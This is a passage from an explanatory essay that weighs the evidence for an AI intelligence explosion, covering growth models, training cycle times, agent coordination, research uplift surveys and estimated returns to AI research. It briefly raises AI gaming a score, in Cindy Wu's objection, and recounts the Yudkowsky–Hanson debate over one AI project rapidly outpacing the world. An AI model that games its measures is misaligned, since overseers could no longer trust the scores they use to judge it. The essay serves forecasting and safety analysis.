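Suppose the first cycle takes one year. If later cycles take 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months. *A* then grows past every limit within that time, even if its gains shrink to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because those gains add up to infinity. If later cycles instead take 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time has no upper limit. *A* then can't become infinite in a finite time, even if it goes from 1 to 2 to 8 to 2,048 and then to a number with more than 600 digits.

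This makes a singularity much harder to achieve than the continuous equation suggests. In continuous models, Ord's intermediate class of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote, occurs only in a narrow range of cases. One is d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*, which might apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. The logarithm of *A* then grows exponentially, so *A* could go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million in equal periods. Once Ord takes cycles into account, growth of this general kind becomes the normal result of a strong loop whose cycle time can't shrink to zero.

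Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, its growth rate would rise forever, but the measure would still be finite on every date.

The choice of measure matters too. If an AI system reaches perfect accuracy on some set of tasks, the average time it works on them before making a mistake becomes infinite, but the system may still be poor at everything else. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI can complete, could also go to infinity without the AI becoming infinitely capable in any interesting sense.

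Ord expects self-improvement cycles to reach a minimum length, which would divide an explosion into phases. Human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over, the cycles shorten and growth accelerates. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, and later it levels off near some ceiling. If each cycle doubles capability and the minimum is one month, capability grows about 4,000-fold a year in the fast phase. Ord's argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that progress will become infinite on some date, but it doesn't show that progress would be manageable. As he points out, making research just ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

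### What sets the length of a cycle

How long each round of self-improvement takes depends on what the AI is improving. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds or minutes. Training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* identifies building new chip factories as the slowest step. Ord thinks the fastest loops will run out of improvements quickly, because there is a limit to how much a better scaffold can help an unchanged model.

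Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a rough research note from March 2025, examined how much training time would matter. Its central assumption is that efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to take half as long, training must also become twice as fast. A laboratory can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, or after eleven instead of ten in the worked case above.

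Retraining is a bigger obstacle when automation starts suddenly. Forethought also simulated a laboratory that automates all its research while training runs still take 100 days. With one typical set of assumptions, software efficiency reached infinity in about 5 months if every improvement took effect at once, and in about 16 months with retraining. Starting with 30-day runs shortened the 16 months to about 10. The simulation can still reach infinity because it updates the AI continuously, not just at the end of each run.

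Burtsev adds an explicit delay to the growth equation and finds, like Forethought, that the delay doesn't change the threshold for acceleration. But it does limit the speed, because with a reproduction number of 1.2, a small extra gain in capability can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per cycle, however many staff and chips a laboratory has. If a cycle takes six months, the limit is 1.44 a year.

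Whether training can keep getting shorter depends on how much of the work computers can do at the same time. Many training steps need the result of the one before. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but don't necessarily make any single experiment finish sooner. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways around this limit, such as repeatedly improving a model that has already been trained, but say there is no direct evidence on how far these methods can go.

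Jones's equation has no such limit. With λ = 0.6, 100,000 times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast and finish a year's research in under nine hours. The economist Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once is limited at any given moment. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise that limit, but developing them also takes research.

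The outcome then depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

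This weakens a common argument for an explosion, which infers λ/β from the past growth of efficiency and research effort. Even if λ was greater than β for a few thousand human researchers, the same values may not hold for millions of AI workers. But AI workers may be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share all their results. Trammell suggests testing this by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size the extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

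## Whether more capable AI makes research faster

Jones's equation uses the number of researchers as an input. To apply it to AI, a modeller has to decide how many researchers a more capable AI is equivalent to, which depends on how the AI helps.

### Better, faster and more numerous researchers

Consider a project of 20 experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Every experiment needs a day of thought and two days of computing, so one researcher finishes in 60 days. AI could change this in three ways:

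- A *faster* researcher, who thinks ten times as quickly, finishes in 42 days, because the computing still takes 40.
- *More* researchers barely help. Ten copies still need about 60 days, because nobody can plan an experiment before the last one ends.
- A *better* researcher, who chooses experiments well enough to need only ten, finishes in 30 days.

If the experiments didn't depend on each other, ten copies with enough chips would finish in six days.

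Many models combine these effects in a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labour as

effective AI labour = *C*^γ × *K*

Here *C* is the AI's capability (in the earlier equation it was compute), *K* is the inference compute that runs it, and γ (gamma) measures how much capability counts relative to inference compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and set *C* = e^ECI. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies that γ is about 0.15 to 0.3. One more ECI point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, is then worth the same as 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute.

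The effect on total research effort is smaller, because laboratories also spend money on staff and experiments. In this model, a one-point gain raises total effort by roughly γ times the share of research spending that goes on inference. If γ is 0.3 and the share is 10 per cent, the increase is about 3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration needs an increase of about 15 per cent, which would require a 50 per cent share if γ is 0.3, or the entire budget if γ is 0.15. Companies don't publish this share, but it is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

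The formula may greatly undervalue capability, because it assumes that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. According to the formula, a laboratory could match Opus 4.8 by giving the older model 11 to 120 times as much compute. That may be true of routine work, but running more copies of the older model will not finish a task it cannot do. The estimate of γ is also shaky, because it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

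### What intelligence can achieve by itself

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI system could improve itself without help from the wider economy. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability before anyone else could react. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later account of this scenario, describes a small team that needs very little computing power and a takeoff lasting days, weeks or perhaps months. Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Fairly small changes in brain design separate people from chimpanzees, but only people build rockets, so he thought a few improvements in an AI's design might also have enormous effects.

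Hanson replied that economies grow through a vast number of small innovations, which people make in many places and then sell or copy. A firm with excellent tools for making better tools still buys almost everything else from other firms, and its rivals learn from it. To overtake the world, one AI project would have to improve itself faster than everyone else combined could improve things.

So far, Hanson has been more accurate about the size of the project. Leading models need huge numbers of chips from outside suppliers, and competing laboratories are often only months apart. But Hanson also expected capable AI to require a great deal of separately built knowledge, and a few general learning methods have supplied most of it. The two disagreed more about where an explosion would happen than about whether one could, and Hanson himself forecasts the whole economy doubling within weeks.

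François Chollet, who later created the ARC reasoning tests for AI, doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture, so a better brain alone achieves little. A person who grew up without human contact, for example, would not do physics. He also argued that most of humanity's problem-solving ability lies outside any one brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and pointed out that no genius has ever designed a brain better than their own.

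Yudkowsky answered that a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't do physics either, so the brain must matter too. No genius has had the means to rebuild a brain, whereas AI developers constantly rebuild their systems. Language models also begin with much of the culture Chollet describes, because they learn from its written record. Chollet's argument is still a good reason to expect that an AI's tools, data and opportunities to experiment will limit its progress.

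In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. The hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines exceed people by perhaps as much as people exceed mice. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one.

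Thorstad is also wary of loose claims about growth in intelligence, such as that AI became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. That figure comes from doubling every two years, as computer hardware roughly did, but running 33 million times as many calculations clearly doesn't produce 33 million times as much research.

This last criticism is sound, and it applies to benchmark scores as well as chips. The demand for extraordinary evidence is weaker against more modest forecasts, such as a few years of much faster research. The fact that new ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out acceleration, because automation would also increase the amount of research.

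### The analogy with mathematics

A more recent argument relies on what AI has already done. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, considers this a preview of what will happen in AI research.

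Patel thinks AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, because developers can then give it thousands of rounds of practice. Mathematics and much of AI research are like this. For example, a computer can easily measure how well a new model predicts text that was not in its training data.

He argues that skill at well-defined problems should matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care more about new concepts than long lists of solved problems, whereas an AI company mainly wants training methods that work, even if nobody can explain them. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Researchers already knew that "attention", its central component, was useful, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years sooner. A persistent AI with wide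 knowledge of the literature might have done so.

Patel therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and around the clock. Results may not increase as much as work does. In the project with 20 dependent experiments, automated researchers would spend most of the time they saved waiting for computers.

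Cindy Wu objected that somebody first has to decide what to measure, and that turning a vague goal into a score that AI cannot game is most of the job. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good general measures already exist, such as prediction of unseen text. He also suggests testing how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that real breakthroughs tend to help everywhere, citing the transformer, which researchers invented for translation and which now also generates images. This answers Wu fairly well for basic learning methods, but less well for qualities such as sound judgement over a long project, which are much harder to score.

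Answers are also harder to check in AI research than in formal mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation and near certainty. To test a new training method, researchers often have to train a model, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Sometimes the better idea scores worse at first. In *Terence Tao*, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of planets moving in circles around the sun made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model. An AI trained only to maximise accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model. Similarly, a promising AI design may need years of refinement before it beats the standard one.

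### What more agents add

The technologist Ramez Naam points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the number of agents behind the Navier–Stokes result doesn't show how much each one contributed. The result also seems to show the power of a huge research team, but measuring each agent's contribution would require comparing groups of different sizes, as in the comparison Trammell suggests.

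Naam thinks extra agents mostly add speed. They can solve many separate problems at once, but they help much less with a problem that is too hard for one agent. In the experiments he reviews, each tenfold increase in agents adds a small gain in ability that is at best equal to the previous gain and often smaller. He notes that Chan and colleagues instead assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

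He also cites figures from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each (the word fragments that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase in experiments, the elasticity is about 0.1, so doubling the experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. This probably understates the benefit, because some tokens may have gone into designing better experiments and a shortage of chips may have limited how many the researchers could run.

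Smaller experiments suggest why returns diminish. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of agents with Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a team can be than one worker when some steps must happen in sequence. As the law predicts, teams generally gained most on tasks with many independent parts. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li and Gu (2026) had identical agents work one after another and found that adding agents could make the results worse because of the effort of coordinating them.

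Identical agents also tend to make the same mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that adding agents brings diminishing returns in every kind of team, but that these set in later when the agents differ. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though they are much less varied now.

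Better training could weaken some of these limits. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* reports that agents learned to organise themselves in groups, though its author had expected people to spend years learning how to organise them. So past experiments are a poor guide to how well future agents will coordinate.

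### Research judgement

Better judgement would reduce the number of experiments needed, which working faster or adding staff cannot do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains some of the most direct evidence on whether AI is acquiring that judgement.

Anthropic's models are already excellent at reaching a goal someone else set. The company regularly asks them to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

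In a more open-ended test, agents investigated how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is the difficulty with comparing AI research to mathematics.

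To test judgement, Anthropic searched its researchers' working sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a person had chosen a wrong next step, and found 129. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the person's step or the AI's was better. It rated the AI's step better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

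This result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose only moments when the person's decision had room for improvement. Anthropic itself says that the comparison is not like for like. Suppose people go wrong in 10 out of 100 decisions. An AI that improves on 64 per cent of those fixes about six, but if it also spoils a tenth of the 90 good decisions, it makes nine worse and does more harm than good. The improvement between models is more informative, since all of them were tested on the same moments. Even so, with 129 cases, random variation could move the 64 per cent by about 8 points either way, and a judge from the same family of models may favour Claude's way of working.

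Anthropic argues that a lack of judgement may not hold AI back for long, because most progress comes from patiently scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. Even if Claude never learned to choose research directions, people could do that small part of the work and leave the rest to AI. If choosing directions took up 5 per cent of their time, they could in principle supervise 20 times as much research. But they would need chips for 20 times as many experiments, and more experiments would help little if people couldn't choose them well at that pace.

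### Why faster tasks don't mean equally faster research

The best-known experiment on AI and programming found that AI slowed developers down. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they already worked on (Fortune, 2025). METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

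The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. METR began a second trial but could not get reliable results. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, which left no proper comparison group. The first trial still shows that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, which matters because most of the newer evidence consists of people's own estimates.

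METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working about 3 times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value differ partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project has little need for one.

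Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

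Measures of output have similar problems. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold.

A large speed-up on one task can lead to a much smaller speed-up in overall progress. Suppose AI makes a researcher 3 times as fast at coding, which takes up 40 per cent of the working week. The other work takes as long as before, so the researcher gets through only 1.36 times as much work overall. If this is equivalent to having 1.36 times as many researchers, and λ is 0.6 as in the earlier example, progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast.

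A feedback loop also depends less on the total benefit of AI than on how much each new generation adds. METR's respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. By these estimates, the value of their work rose by about 54 per cent in the first year and would rise by only 25 per cent in the second. Such guesses are too unreliable to show that the benefits of better AI are shrinking. Measuring the progress of a whole laboratory avoids some of these problems, and METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI.

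## How quickly AI research runs into diminishing returns

Whether extra research by AI can outpace the rising difficulty of discoveries depends on the returns to research, λ/β. Economists have studied these returns in industries much older than AI.

### Steady progress from ever more researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared research effort with results in agriculture, medicine, computing and other fields. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find*, they found that productivity in each field had kept growing at its old rate, but the number of researchers had grown enormously, so each researcher was achieving much less than before.

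Computer chips are the most famous case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" From the early 1970s to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. By the end of that period, each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

The chip figures don't by themselves support the conclusion that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, although people often cite this result as evidence against one. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years, while research effort doubled about four times, so the returns to research were about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If better chips had increased the supply of chip researchers, as better AI increases the supply of AI researchers in the growth equation, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were becoming much harder to find.

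Economists also disagree about why researchers now achieve less. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, notes that US productivity grows more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, although research has expanded. Many economists think discoveries have become harder to make, but Asterisk disputes this. The White House science office appears to blame problems at universities and the agencies that fund them. If those institutions are the problem, AI companies might avoid it. But the chip industry, which consists largely of private companies with strong reasons to use their researchers well, still needed 18 times as many.

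### Estimating the returns for software

Researchers can estimate the returns for AI software without measuring λ and β separately. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing at a constant rate, the rise in research effort must have exactly offset the rise in difficulty, so

λ × growth rate of research effort = β × growth rate of algorithmic efficiency

and therefore

returns to research = λ/β = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

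If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the returns are 1. If efficiency doubles each year while effort quadruples, the returns are 0.5, because growth rates are measured logarithmically here and ln 2 is half of ln 4.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared statistical methods for this kind of problem in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and Eth and Davidson studied the same problem for AI software in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies imply that β is above zero, which means that progress would slow down if research effort stayed constant. This leaves open whether a growing AI workforce could offset the slowdown.

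Ho and Parker Whitfill addressed that question for Epoch AI in 2025, using two measures of research effort. When they measured effort by counting published papers, as earlier work had done, their central estimates of the returns were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, but the range of estimates was wide enough to include values below 1.

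Ho and Whitfill's other measure of research effort combined OpenAI's staff and computing power. Since late 2022, its staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They guessed that compute took about two thirds of the research budget and weighted it accordingly, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency growing threefold a year, the returns are about 0.95. If AI supplied more labour but the compute for experiments stayed fixed, they would cut all their estimates by two thirds, which would put them all below 1.

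### What the estimates miss

Ho and Whitfill don't have much confidence in these numbers. A count of papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer relies on residual connections, which carry information past a layer of a neural network, and that idea draws heavily on work in computer vision. The figures for OpenAI leave out the academic research that the company learns from.

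This second omission could make the returns look too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so total research effort has grown more slowly than OpenAI's. If total effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, the returns would be about 1.6 rather than 0.95. But academics can't test their ideas on the largest models, so many of those ideas may be of little use to the companies.

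The data on results are no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for the whole period and had to assume it was constant. Progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, but this wouldn't be visible in the average.

They also doubt that the growth equation applies. It was designed for economies in which the number of researchers and their results grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an AI workforce could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also leaves out the researchers' intelligence, which matters because even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. If intelligence matters more than the number of researchers, the true returns could be much higher. But a modeller who treats intelligence as the result of research should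 also measure progress in intelligence, and intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments instead of more statistics on old data. They suggest three:

- Train models with different combinations of algorithms and data, to find out how much of the progress comes from better data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover.
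- Test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Only a few companies have enough chips to do the last of these at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but a company could collect them in an afternoon.

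METR measured how much AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, as the agents spend more money. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but the agents had almost stopped making progress by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

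Cunningham and colleagues compare this to apple-picking, in which the agents quickly take all the fruit they can reach. METR's curve is the most direct evidence that AI research by AI can run into diminishing returns quickly. But it comes from a single run on one task, which human programmers had already worked on intensively. A more capable model may also find improvements that these agents could not, and a feedback loop depends on whether it does.

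Some of the diminishing returns may come from how researchers choose topics. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) describes an analysis by Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and colleagues of computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. The analysis suggests that major AI breakthroughs draw so many researchers towards the winning approach that the range of ideas available for the next discovery shrinks. If so, some good ideas are hard to find mainly because few people are looking for them. AI systems that do research could explore more of these ideas, unless they all make the same choices.

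### The 15 per cent threshold

The returns to research are only one part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the returns to 1 because efficiency, staff and chips have all roughly tripled every year. They set the effect of efficiency on capability to 6.5, based on a comparison of models' ECI scores with their training compute. They assume that a better algorithm helps as much as a proportional increase in training compute, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

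They have almost no evidence for the remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to keep its pace. With returns of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. The loop therefore keeps its pace only if 4.5 more ECI points double research effort, or add about 15 per cent per point (1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154). Anthropic would have reached this threshold if the one-point step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its overall research 15 per cent more productive.

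They then estimate the actual effect from *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance raises a person's or team's productivity. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any uplift for engineers. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 means that uplift doubles every 8 points, or grows about 9 per cent per point.

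By this calculation, the loop's strength is 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.56. At that strength, AI speeds up research, but not enough for the acceleration to continue without more staff and chips. The loop would have reached the threshold if research had become almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

### Testing the 9 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. If the true uplift were twofold, the top of the range for added value in METR's survey, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point.

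The uplift also applies only to people's work, and research needs chips as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in labour then raises total research effort by about a third of 1 per cent. A fourfold increase in labour would multiply research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Research effort would double only every 24 points, and the loop would be about five times too weak.

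Averaging over 16 points may have the opposite effect, because it could hide a recent increase. Suppose AI had made research 1.2 times as productive after the first 8 points and 4 times as productive after all 16. Research effort would then have doubled every 4.6 points over the last 8, almost exactly the pace the threshold requires. No public series of uplift measurements exists that could rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calculation also combines an uplift reported for Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

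The estimate of the returns leaves out the recent surge in inference compute. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that runs coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If inference makes up 10 per cent of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, research effort grows about 4.3-fold. If efficiency still only triples, the returns fall to 0.76 and the threshold rises to about 20 per cent per point.

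This doesn't show that the returns have fallen. Efficiency may be growing faster too, and the method assumes steady growth, so a sudden increase in effort can lower the estimate before the extra effort produces results. Cunningham and colleagues keep the returns at 1 partly because their figure for algorithmic progress comes from 2024, before the surge. This is consistent, but it means their estimate describes the period before AI agents did much of the research.

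The rate of algorithmic progress matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows how each would change the result if research effort tripled every year and the figure of 6.5 stayed the same.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
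| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Initial training, the figure they use | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| The whole development process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| The whole development process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

On Ho's February 2026 estimate of tenfold growth, the 9 per cent gain would exceed the threshold and AI progress would already be accelerating by itself. However, this estimate is hard to reconcile with the figure of 6.5. Training compute has also been growing four- or fivefold a year, so efficiency and compute together should add about 25 ECI points a year. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, or fewer than 20 a year. Either efficiency grew more slowly than tenfold, or each gain in efficiency added less capability than Cunningham and colleagues assume. Either way, the threshold would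 be higher than 7 per cent.

The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence about its strength at the end of that period.

### Naam's estimate

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He thinks the loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself, whereas the calculation with a fourfold uplift implies it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

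Most of the gap disappears if people's work is only a third of research. The loop is then about five times too weak with a fourfold uplift, and about eleven times too weak with a twofold uplift. The formula for effective AI labour gives a similar result. If inference takes 10 per cent of research spending, each ECI point adds only a tenth to a fifth of what the threshold requires. Naam's range is therefore plausible for a laboratory that spends most of its budget on chips for experiments and little on AI agents.

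It could also go out of date quickly, because both calculations depend on how laboratories divide their spending. If inference rose from 10 to 30 per cent of the research budget, the loop would be three times as strong under the second calculation, even if the models were no better at research.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* has since given more reasons to doubt that higher benchmark scores produce much more research. It compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In real work, AI completes much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. Modellers have the least evidence for the link between benchmark scores and real research, and if higher scores add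 less research than they assume, the feedback loop is weaker than their models imply.

Naam accepts that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, calls the argument cogent but says that it rests on many assumptions and that people will have to wait and see. This is fair, but the case for an explosion also rests on assumptions about the same quantities.

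A more specific objection is that Naam's figure describes only the loop's current strength. A loop five times too weak would reach the threshold in just over two years if its strength doubled every year. To rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, he would need to show both that the loop is weak and that it is strengthening slowly.

### The rising price of progress

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas on what companies pay for better AI. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more research money than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

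The price of an ECI point is rising, but this is weak evidence about an explosion, partly because of how the ECI works. Each point represents a proportional gain in efficiency or training compute, so a steady rise in the score requires exponential growth in efficiency or compute. If a company triples its research spending every year and gains 15 points every year, the price of a point triples annually, whether the returns to research are 0.5, 1 or 2.

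Garicano and Imas's conclusion about ideas is more informative because it comes from a model of the feedback loop. But they conclude only that β is greater than zero, which doesn't rule out an explosion unless β is also large compared with λ. In chip research, β was clearly above zero, since the effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, yet returns were still about 5. Garicano and Imas do show that companies have been buying progress with rapidly growing budgets. If those budgets stopped growing, AI would have to supply all the additional research effort.

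The same issue arose in the debate about METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company was recently improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), some sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Twice as much progress from twice as much research would not show that the returns are above 1.

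AI companies could settle much of this disagreement by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and inference, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Both the 15 per cent threshold and Naam's estimate depend on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

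## Limits set by computing power, data and human work

In an intelligence explosion, AI labour would grow enormously while other inputs grew slowly or not at all. Even a feedback loop that is strong at first could then stall for lack of people, chips or data.

### Work that stays at human speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days of the work instantly. The other 10 days still need people, so the project can go at most 10 times faster. If only 5 days need people, the limit is 20 times. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the blog Technologik, suggests that the last 5 per cent may consist of taste, creativity and bureaucracy.

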